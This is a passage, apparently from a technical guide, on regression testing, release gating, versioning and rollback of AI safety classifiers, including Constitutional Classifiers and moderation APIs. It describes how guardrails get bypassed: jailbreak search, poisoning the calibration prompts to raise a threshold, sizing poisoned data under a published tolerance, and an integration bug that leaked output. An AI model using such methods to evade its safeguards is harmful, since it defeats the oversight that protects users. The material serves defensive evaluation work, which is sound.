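| Fresh variants of each class | Detection that depends on familiar wording |
| Attack classes not yet used in training | Loss of general ability |
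| Harmless look-alikes | Blocking a style or subject instead of a harmful request |
| Ordinary traffic | More everyday false alarms |
| Every language that customers use | Losses in languages with little training data |
| Long and multi-turn inputs | Errors that short, single prompts don't trigger |
| Narrow subjects and formats | Poisoning aimed at, say, legal questions |

The team needs a separate result for each part of the regression suite, because an average can look acceptable even when one part fails badly. In Uber's *Persona Guardrail* paper, a general-purpose language model used as a guardrail was 85.7% accurate overall and caught 92.6% of attacks, but only 57.3% of requests outside the AI system's intended job.

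The suite should include attack classes that the classifier hasn't trained on yet, because an update can make it worse at detecting them. They're easy to leave out, since nobody expects the classifier to do well on them. Sangfor's second update trained its guardrail on misinformation about territory, and F1 on a set of attacks disguised in mathematical symbols fell from 78.2% to 70.8%. Ming and colleagues' release rule counts only the new threat and those from earlier rounds, so neither this drop nor a four-point drop on OpenAI's moderation benchmark in the gambling round affected the release decisions.

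The suite also needs written rules for labelling ambiguous cases. Persona Guardrail blocked 92.2% of test messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. Labelling these messages "should block" meant that the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6% of permitted messages, while labelling them "should allow" raised that share to 17.1%. If two people label the suite differently before and after an update, they could mistake their disagreement for a regression.

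### Searching for old attacks again

A stored jailbreak is useful for checking that the classifier still blocks a known attack. But if the team reruns the same 200 role-play prompts after every update, and repairs the classifier whenever one gets through, the classifier will eventually block those 200 prompts but may still miss new ones that attackers write.

Fresh variants help, but those written in advance aren't tailored to the new version's particular weaknesses. An attacker tries a prompt, sees it fail, changes it and tries again. To test an old attack class properly, the team has to repeat this search against the new version.

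Angioni and colleagues compared seven image classifiers in pairs, treating one as the old model and the other as the new one. They searched for harmful alterations to each test image separately against each model. Even when the new model resisted attacks better on average, the search succeeded against it on roughly 2% to 6% of images where the search against the old model had failed. A test that reused only the alterations found against the old model could have missed these failures.

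The rate for jailbreaks could be quite different, since an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt instead of adjusting a few pixels, but the same approach works. The team gives its testers, or an automated attacker, the same number of attempts against each version, because a longer search will usually find more jailbreaks. Suppose the attacker may reword each of 100 harmful requests ten times. If it gets 5 of them past the old version and 12 past the new one, the new version is probably easier to attack, even if both block every stored prompt.

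Testing each new version takes less work if the team has saved the attackers as well as their prompts, because it can run the attackers again, as DARWIN did.

### How many prompts a test needs

AdaptiveGuard caught all 50 test prompts after each of its updates. If a classifier's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching 50 independent attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This chance only drops to 5% when *p* reaches 5.8%, so a perfect score on 50 prompts is still consistent with a miss rate that high.

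| Attacks tested, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The prompts also have to be different enough to count as separate evidence. If a team writes 500 prompts by putting 20 requests into each of 25 templates, the classifier may catch or miss all the prompts in a template together. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *r* is the correlation between results from the same template. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

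False positive rates need far larger tests because the rates are so small. To tell a rate of *p₁* from *p₂*, the number of harmless prompts per version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts. With only 1,000, the team would expect one false alarm from the old version and two from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

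If the 23,500 prompts are sampled from ordinary traffic, nearly all of them are harmless, and reviewers only need to read the ones a version flags. In this example, the old version flags about 24 prompts and the new one about 47.

### Comparing both versions on the same prompts

The team can manage with fewer prompts if it runs both versions on the same ones. Prompts on which the versions agree then say nothing about which is better, and the team can concentrate on the rest. McNemar's test, which Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes as a comparison of two trained models on the same observations, uses only these disagreements:

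*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

For false alarms, *b* is the number of harmless prompts that only the new version flags, and *c* is the number that only the old one flags. If the versions are equally good, a disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, and *z* will usually be between −1.96 and 1.96.

Suppose the old version flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and the new one 0.2%, and the new version still flags four fifths of what the old one did. The team would then need roughly 11,000 prompts instead of 23,500 per version. It might find 13 prompts that only the new version flags and 2 that only the old one flags, so *z* = 11/√15 = 2.8, which is good evidence of a real increase. (With counts this small, an exact calculation based on coin flips is safer, but here it leads to the same conclusion.)

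The test measures only the net change, so if an update newly blocks 60 harmless prompts and stops blocking 60 others, *z* is zero. The users whose prompts are newly blocked will still complain, and those prompts may all be about the same subject. Someone should read the prompts whose classification changed, even when the test finds no significant difference.

### Forty tests at once

A suite with many attack classes, languages and subjects will produce false alarms of its own. If the team runs 40 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of reporting a regression that isn't there, the chance of at least one such report is

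1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

A team that had to investigate every report would soon start ignoring them. One remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each one reports a regression only when its result is significant at the 0.125% level. This keeps the chance of any false report across the suite to at most 5%, but each test needs more data. Distinguishing false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would take about 50,000 prompts per version instead of 23,500.

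The team could also repeat each failed test on fresh prompts and act only if it fails again. A class with no real regression would then fail both tests 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one such false alarm among 40 classes would be about 10%. But the team would also miss more real regressions. If each test catches 80% of them, requiring two failures catches only 64%. For attack classes that could help someone build a weapon, it would be better to hold the release after the first failure and accept some wasted work.

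### Which version to compare with

A release gate needs to specify which version an update is compared with, as well as how large a drop is allowed. Sangfor's gate compares each version only with the previous one, so six updates that each used the full five-point tolerance could leave the guardrail 30 points worse on an old attack.

Medical regulators call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates companies that repeatedly update diagnostic software. It considers comparing each update with the current version and with the first approved one. In the simulations, simple approval policies without a guaranteed limit on errors regularly let performance decline.

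The invented detection rates below show how the choice matters when the tolerance is five points. The classifier first trains on the attack in version 2, then gradually forgets it.

| Version | Detection rate | Compared with previous version | Compared with version 1 | Compared with best past version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 96% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 92% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
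| 4 | 88% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 84% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Comparing with the first version keeps the classifier from falling far below its starting point but doesn't protect anything it learned later. Only comparing with the best past version limits the total loss to five points.

However, the best past score is partly luck. Suppose ten versions all catch 95% of a certain attack, and the team tests each on a new sample of 200 prompts. The best of the ten scores will be around 97%, so an equally good eleventh version would seem about two points worse. The team can avoid this by keeping the best past version and running it on the same fresh prompts as the candidate.

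A five-point tolerance also allows a large relative increase in misses when a classifier is already good. If detection falls from 99% to 94%, six times as many attacks get through. For dangerous attack classes, it makes more sense to limit that relative increase, for example by rejecting any version that misses more than one and a half times as many attacks as the best past version.

The team also has to decide how much evidence of a decline is enough to block a release. If the gate rejects a version only when the decline is statistically significant, small tests are dangerously easy to pass. Suppose that, out of 50 attacks, a new version misses five that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed. Its detection rate is eight points lower, but McNemar's test gives *z* = 1.6, which is not significant at the 5% level, so the version passes.

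Feng, Emerson and Simon instead require evidence that an update is worse than the reference by no more than a set margin on any measure, and better on at least one. Fifty prompts are too few to show that the loss is below five points, because even if both versions gave identical verdicts on all of them, the rate of new misses could still be as high as 5.8%. This kind of proof requires several hundred varied prompts per attack class. A team may not have that many for rare attacks, and a person will then have to decide on limited evidence.

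### Choosing among several candidates

Developers often train several candidates and release the one with the best test score. That score is too high, because it is partly due to luck. Sunaryono measured the effect on five collections of prediction tasks, some clinical. Among updates that improved the validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% did no better or did worse on data set aside from the start. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, the share was between 38% and 64%. For gains above two points, it was at most 4%.

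Sunaryono's BRIDGE gate divides the labelled data into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts and combines the results. It repeatedly resamples the data to estimate a range for the gain, and accepts the update only if the lower end of that range exceeds a fixed margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, but the gate also rejects real improvements that are small or hard to measure.

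These models were much smaller than guardrails, but guardrail developers make the same kind of choice. If SESG's corrective stage repairs a version that failed, and the team scores the repaired version on the same prompts, the update gets a second chance to pass by luck. A final test on prompts that played no part in earlier decisions would remove that advantage.

Training on the same data can produce noticeably different candidates. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless instructions five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Repeated tests of a single copy also gave different results, because a language model picks its words partly at random.

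A classifier that outputs only a score avoids the second problem but not the first. If a new version seems to have forgotten role-play attacks, training it again with another seed can show whether the new data caused the loss. At Sangfor's six hours per run, five seeds would take 30 hours, so this may be practical only for surprising results. The gate should always test the exact weights the company plans to release, because a model trained with one seed can be unsafe even when the average over five seeds is good.

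### Resetting the threshold

Retraining changes a classifier's scores, so the team has to set a new threshold before it runs the suite. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept an activation probe and its threshold fixed while the language model beneath it changed. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

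In another comparison, the guardrail became too lenient, and detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. A common accuracy measure, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. The probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but the threshold was in the wrong place, and a regression suite that reports only this ranking measure would miss the failure.

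Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to almost exactly 1% in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this test. But those prompts then become a target for poisoning. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaced ten of the prompts with harmful ones that scored very high raised the threshold so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The prompts used to set the threshold therefore need the same source records and checks as the training data.

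The set of harmless prompts used to set the threshold also needs to be large. If a team aims for a false positive rate of 0.1% and uses 10,000 prompts, only about ten of them determine the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%. The team then has to measure the rate on different prompts, because the rate on the original ones will be close to 0.1% whatever the true rate is.

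### Test prompts that leak into training

A classifier that trained on its own test prompts can pass the suite without learning to detect anything new. This can happen by accident when the team draws training and test prompts from the same reports or public collections. Before their fine-tuning experiments, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one public safety dataset and 2,243 from another because the same prompts appeared in their test or calibration data. They compared only the opening prompt of each example, so they missed test prompts that appeared later in some of the longer conversations.

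Proliferation makes leaks harder to spot. If one variant of a jailbreak goes into training and another into the suite, the classifier has already trained on the same trick applied to a similar request, even though no text matches exactly. Uber keeps near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from the same attack campaign on the same side of the split. With proliferated data, this means splitting the original submissions before generating variants.

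Some leakage of test prompts may be impossible to prevent. Ming and colleagues published nine of their test sets, so other companies can check their results and use the prompts. But a system such as GuardrailAgent, which searches the web for new jailbreak collections, could add those prompts to its own store. A private set of recent attacks better shows how the classifier handles prompts it hasn't seen.

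### When the judge changes

Many teams use a language model to label fresh test prompts or decide whether an attack worked. Updating that model can change a classifier's scores even when the classifier stays the same. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar effect in 506 tests of world models, which predict what will happen in a scene. One correction to the test software changed 11 results and moved accuracy by 0.2 points, while another revision changed 214 results and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. A release check that required only that accuracy not fall would have accepted both revisions without anyone reviewing the changed results.

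The simplest precaution is to rescore the old and new classifiers with the same judge, instead of comparing today's result with last month's. The team also needs a few hundred human-labelled examples to test the judge. Otherwise, a more lenient judge could make both classifiers appear to improve.

### Published release rules

Uber and Sangfor described their release rules in 2026. At Uber, an update usually changes written lists of what an AI agent may do, not the classifier's weights. The company tests each candidate on three sets of examples: clear cases that act as a minimum standard, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples from live traffic. The candidate must pass on all three sets and meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. Before it goes live, it also goes through a shadow run and a review by an independent person.

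Uber's description of this gate doesn't include the thresholds. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2% of the interactions it should stop. These figures cover a range of agents, and Uber says acceptable error rates depend on the application.

Sangfor publishes its exact numbers, so the weaknesses in its rule are easier to find. The rule uses F1 and has no separate limit on false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a guardrail that caught every attack but flagged 10% of the harmless prompts would have an F1 score of 95.2%, enough to pass the 95% requirement for a new threat. The rule also doesn't account for the greater uncertainty in scores from small tests.

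In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, a developer who helped build the open safety classifier HaloGuard wants to update guard models without training on the original attacks. The proposal sets separate limits on how much an update may raise the false positive rate (one percentage point) and lower detection of historical attacks (two points). Any sign that test data has leaked disqualifies the update. The project has no results yet, and its false positive limit is too loose for a busy service.

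Publishing a rule lets outsiders find such problems, but attackers can also learn from it how much damage will go unnoticed. An attacker who knows that a company tolerates a five-point drop can try to plant enough poisoned data to cause a four-point drop. The company could reduce this risk by publishing its method and the size of its tests while keeping the prompts, and perhaps the exact tolerances, private.

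## How deployed moderation systems version, release and roll back

A candidate classifier that passes the release gate still has to replace the one in the live product. To do this safely, the team needs to know exactly what it is releasing, try it on real traffic in stages and be able to restore the old version. This is harder for companies that rent a moderation service, because they often can't tell when the provider has changed the classifier.

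### What a version has to record

The same weights can give different verdicts under different settings, so a team that saves only the weights can't reproduce what a version did.

| Part of the version | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The same prompt gets a different score |
| Threshold | The score stays the same, but the verdict can flip |
| Policy text | The classifier reads a different rule, or trains on examples written from one |
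| Prompt template | Different instructions surround the user's text, which can change the score |
| Preprocessing | The classifier receives different text |
| Training-data list | The next retraining produces different weights |

Anthropic's classifiers show how much the policy text matters. The company trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues used the same training method with two constitutions. When the rules covered only chemical weapons, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. When the rules also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

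Preprocessing is easy to leave out of the version record because it happens before the classifier runs. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult at character 600 had no effect on the score. If Jigsaw had raised the limit to 1,000, scores for long comments would have changed even with the same weights.

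A system with several parts has more settings to record. The classifier system that Anthropic described in January 2026 adds the scores of a probe and a separate classifier:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a prompt a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1.5, for a combined score of 0.425. Equal weighting would give 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.3, this small change in weights would turn a block into a pass.

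The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the record also has to name the language model that the system protects. Even a separate filter may behave differently when that model changes. In *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, a post on a Microsoft forum, a developer reports that Microsoft's content filter began rejecting an application's old prompts after the application moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini.

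The simplest way to use such a record is to give each complete set of parts one version number and store that number with every verdict. If a customer complains about a block from three weeks ago, the team can rerun the prompt on the version that blocked it.

### Trying a new version on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The team could therefore measure false alarms and compute use before the system's decisions affected anyone.

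The most useful requests to read are those on which the two versions disagree. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the new version might block 4,000 that the old one allows and allow 2,000 that the old one blocks. Reviewers could read 200 from each group to estimate how many of the changes are improvements.

A shadow run can't fully test a new version, for two reasons. If the old version blocks a request before the language model answers, an exchange classifier running in shadow has no answer to score. Shadow verdicts also have no effect, so users don't rephrase questions that the new version would have blocked, and attackers don't start looking for its weaknesses.

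A partial release, also called a canary release, lets the new version make real decisions for a small share of traffic. At 1% of the traffic in the example, the new version receives about 100,000 harmless requests a day. If the false positive rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, false alarms would rise from about 100 to 200 a day, and the team would probably notice within a day.

Missed attacks are much harder to notice. If 1,000 unsafe requests arrive each day, about 10 go to the new version. At a false negative rate of 5%, it misses one every two days, and at 20% it misses two a day. Neither rate would visibly change the number of blocks. A partial release is therefore a good test for over-blocking but can't replace the attack tests in the regression suite.

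The service should also assign whole accounts to a version, not single requests. Suppose it sends 5% of requests to the new version at random, and an attacker has a prompt that works only on that version. The chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the service assigns accounts instead, the attacker has a 5% chance with each account, however many times they repeat the prompt.

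### Watching the whole system after release

After a full release, the team can track the block rate for each subject and language, the number of appeals, and the distribution of scores. It also needs to count requests that get no verdict. OpenAI can now return moderation scores along with a language model's answer, and warns developers that the result may contain an error instead of scores. If an application treats a missing verdict as "safe", harmful requests get through during an outage.

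A moderation system can fail even when its classifier judges correctly. When outside testers attacked an early version of Anthropic's system, one reported what seemed to be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how the company had connected the classifier to the product. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful answer, but the tester could still receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words).

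That system would have passed a test that looked only at the classifier's verdict. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend end-to-end testing. In practice, this means sending known attacks through the real product after each release and checking the text that comes back.

### What rollback can't undo

To roll back, the team directs traffic to the old version again, and it has to restore every part of that version together. Nobody has tested the old weights with a new threshold, and in Shire and Kim's experiments a mismatched threshold raised one false positive rate from 1% to 15%. An old probe may also need the old language model. If the company has replaced that model, restoring the probe alone may not bring back the old verdicts.

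Rolling back a classifier changes only its future verdicts, so it can't undo dangerous answers that users have already received. If the bad version labelled new training data, those labels stay in the data until someone removes them. Rollback also doesn't remove poisoning if the earlier version was trained on the same planted examples.

The hardest problem with rollback is that it reopens the gap the update closed. Suppose version 7 lets through 50 harmful requests a day that use a new jailbreak. Version 8 blocks them, but it also blocks thousands of harmless legal questions. Returning to version 7 unblocks the legal questions but makes the jailbreak work again, perhaps after more people have learned of it.

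The team could return to version 7 and add a temporary rule that blocks the known jailbreak. The rule would protect against copies of the original prompt, but text patterns did much worse on new variants in Peng and colleagues' tests. The team could also keep version 8 for every subject except law while it retrains. Either option will work quickly only if the team has built and tested it before the emergency.

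A company may reasonably decide not to roll back. Anthropic's June 2026 update for Claude Fable 5 flagged harmless coding requests more often, but returning to the old classifier would have restored the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported.

### Perspective's unannounced changes

Perspective is the best-documented example of a classifier that its provider changed without telling customers. It scores each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it.

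In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Perspective API's scores had changed over time. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that its creators had scored with the API before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic (above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

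A website that blocked similar text scoring above 0.5 would have blocked about half as much of it after these changes, even with the same settings. Some of the lower scores were probably corrections, since early versions of Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. But Jigsaw published no changelog that would have let customers tell corrections from new mistakes.

The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text, and it had scored some of them months before others. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the original answers, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed position. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its answers scored as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

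Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, where it also said that it couldn't announce them all and that scores might change without notice. Customers had no way to keep an old version.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark operators to rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and to rescore everything if the control set's scores change. A company that uses a moderation service can run the same check with a few hundred prompts, including many that score close to its threshold. If the service normally gives a text the same score every time, even a small change suggests an update. The company still needs correct labels and a much larger test to learn whether the update improved the classifier.

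Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, and that the company won't help customers move to another service. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old texts with Perspective to check published results. Researchers will still be able to compare future classifiers with it, because Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

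### Which providers let customers fix a version

The main services differ in how much control they give customers over updates.

| Service | Can customers fix a version? | How do customers learn of changes? | Do scores stay comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Yes, by naming a dated model | Email and documentation for retirements | Not reliably, so thresholds may need adjusting |
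| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filter | Customers can fix settings, but the API version doesn't fix the classifier | No public changelog, according to a forum moderator | Customers report changes for the same input |
| Google text moderation | Requests have a field for the model version | Release notes | No promise in the release notes |
| Perspective | No | Some posts in an online group | No |
| Llama Guard | Yes, by keeping the downloaded weights | Meta releases each generation under a new name | Only within one generation |

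OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and a name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can switch to a newer model at any time. In *Moderation Model Changed*, a forum user quotes an email in which OpenAI gave one day's notice before updating the "latest" version of an earlier model. The email advised customers who wanted a static version to switch to "stable".

Customers should also include the model name in each request. A developer explains in *Choose the latest Moderation model* that requests without it went to an older model, text-moderation-007, which didn't flag the question "Which artist could help with a murder?" The reply included the name of the model that produced it, so an application that logs this name can detect a change of model immediately.

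OpenAI calibrated the scores of its 2024 model to reflect the likelihood that a text belongs to a category. This should make thresholds easier to reuse with a later model calibrated the same way, but OpenAI still warns in its current guide that thresholds may need adjusting.

OpenAI has also published a partial version record for the dated model. It describes the sources of the training data in general terms, defines each category and gives a test score for each. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. The record doesn't list the thresholds or the training examples. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024, so they don't measure how well it handles newer attacks.

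OpenAI's retirement rules limit how long a customer can keep any version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. It advises customers to run typical requests on both the old and new models before switching. No moderation model is currently listed for retirement, but the older text-only moderation models, including the "stable" one, stopped working in October 2025.

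**Microsoft.** Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter. *Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025) describes a product that used GPT-4 to turn incident reports into structured data. In July 2025 the filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time as suspected self-harm, probably because the report described injuries. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, although Donoher hadn't changed the prompt, the model or the filter settings.

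A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft has no public changelog for the filter and can adjust its classifiers without changing the API version. The API version, a date that a program includes in each request, fixes the format of requests and replies but not the classifier that produces the verdict.

Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reports a similar change at LG Electronics. The filter had blocked a Korean request for the latest technology news as high-severity violence, then began to let it through as low severity. This looks like an improvement, but Lee couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or would last. In its published reply, Microsoft recommended filter settings but didn't say whether the classifier had changed. Neither customer's account proves that Microsoft updated the filter, and such cases are hard to resolve because there is no changelog.

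Donoher's case also shows that a control set may need repeated runs. If the filter blocks a prompt 60% of the time, a single run has a 40% chance of missing the problem. With five runs, the chance of seeing no block falls to about 1%.

Since February 2025, Microsoft has let customers choose a filter configuration for each request, so they can try new settings on a small share of traffic. When Microsoft introduced a new default policy, DefaultV2, in 2024, it applied the policy only to new deployments, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. Two deployments at one company could therefore filter the same prompt differently because they were created at different times.

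Moving to a different Microsoft product can also change what the output means. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that customers move from the older Content Moderator to Azure AI Content Safety. Content Moderator gave a yes-or-no label for each type of content, while the newer service gives several severity levels. Customers who switch must choose new thresholds, because a "yes" from the old service doesn't correspond to any particular level in the new one.

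In July 2024, Google added a severity score to its text moderation and let customers specify the model version in their requests, according to Google Cloud's *Version history*. Choosing a version gives customers more control than they had with Perspective, which came from the same corporate group. But it keeps results stable only if Google doesn't change the model behind that version number.

**Llama Guard.** Anyone can download the weights of Meta's guard models. A company that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, because Meta can't change or retire that copy. The company still has to save its threshold, its prompt template and the list of harm categories in the prompt. It also has to find new attacks and retrain the model. Results from different generations of Llama Guard aren't directly comparable, since Meta has changed both the underlying models and the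 categories.

### Fixed versions and automatic updates

A fixed version keeps a customer's results stable, but attackers can keep looking for its weaknesses. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public contest in which 339 people attacked one of its systems, and it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged. Nobody got past all eight of the contest's levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that with a real product it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness.

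With automatic updates, customers get fixes sooner but also receive any regressions before they have tested for them. Suppose an update closes a gap that lets through 50 harmful requests a day, and a customer tests it for 14 days before accepting it. The delay lets through 700 harmful requests that an automatic update would have blocked.

Now suppose one update in four doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A customer who receives 10 million harmless requests a day, accepts updates immediately and takes two days to notice the problem would block an extra 20,000 requests per bad update, or 5,000 per update on average. If testing would have caught the problem, waiting is better only when one missed attack does less harm than about seven false alarms (5,000 / 700).

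An operator whose classifier blocks requests for help with weapons should accept updates quickly, because a missed attack is far worse than the problems a quick update may cause. A forum that filters rude comments may prefer to wait. Researchers who compare results over several years need a fixed version, even if a better one is available.

A customer can enforce the verdicts of a fixed version while running the latest version in shadow, then switch once the tests pass. A deadline for switching would stop the old version from staying in use just because nobody has time to test the new one. This arrangement works with OpenAI's service, which offers model names for both fixed versions and the latest one, but not with a service that has only one current version.

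### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. They show real progress, though less than the headline figures suggest.

Anthropic built the prototype to resist attacks and accepted a very high rate of false alarms. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a single technique that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

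The revised version, described in the same paper, has four main changes: a much longer list of permitted subjects, new thresholds, training examples disguised in more ways, and smaller, cheaper classifiers. The developers chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. Under one limit, the system's refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than an unprotected model's.

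In an automated test, the revised system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the language model alone. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic says the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant.

The January 2026 version combines an exchange classifier with a two-stage design, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the check that uses more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute and a refusal rate of 0.05%, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%.

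That comparison mixes two measurements. The 0.38% is an increase over an unprotected model, measured in conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. If conversations contained ten queries on average, 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.5% of conversations. The figures also cover different subjects, because the early one comes from rules about chemical weapons only.

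Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison because they built their own copy of the earlier design and reported its refusal rate on live traffic alongside those of the newer systems.

| System | Refusals | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Revised version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Sample of 5,000 conversations |
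| Revised version, wider weapons rules | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Rebuilt earlier design | 0.073% | Production queries |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Production queries |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | Production queries |
| January 2026 version | 0.050% | Production queries during a month-long shadow run |

By this measure, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the earlier design, not by 87%. The January version also refused slightly more queries than the two systems before it. These figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the systems protected different Claude models at different times. The clearest improvement is that the new system needs about 3.5% of the extra computation that the rebuilt design needed.

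The evidence on attacks is encouraging, but it has similar limits and could reflect luck. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the January version and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the two newest systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the criteria for judging answers. These changes probably helped the testers, so they may make the new system look weaker than it is. But experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. A system may therefore have universal jailbreaks even if a reward programme finds none.

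Later versions cover more subjects, which also changes what their refusal figures measure. Fable 5's launch figure of less than 5% is up to a hundred times the January figure, but it counts sessions instead of queries and also covers cybersecurity and biology. To compare the generations fairly, Anthropic would have to run each on the same traffic with the same rules, then let testers attack each for the same amount of time.

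### Whether a changed safeguard needs a new safety test

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out the protections a dangerous model needs before release. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company described it in February 2025, allows it to deploy a model with dangerous weapons-related abilities if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A classifier update can raise or lower that risk, so the policy gives Anthropic a reason to test again. But the policy sets a requirement for the level of risk and leaves the company to decide which updates are large enough to need a new test.

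Cunningham and colleagues recommend that human testers attack the classifier regularly, because a team that relies on automated tests can end up with a classifier that does well only on those tests. This is non-binding advice from engineers, and they don't specify how soon after an update the testing should happen.

A stricter framework could use the version record to decide which tests a release needs. Any change to the weights, threshold, policy text, template, preprocessing or protected model would require the full regression suite, and a change to the weights or the protected model would also require a new round of attacks by human testers. An urgent fix could go out after the automated tests alone, with a fixed deadline for the human testing.
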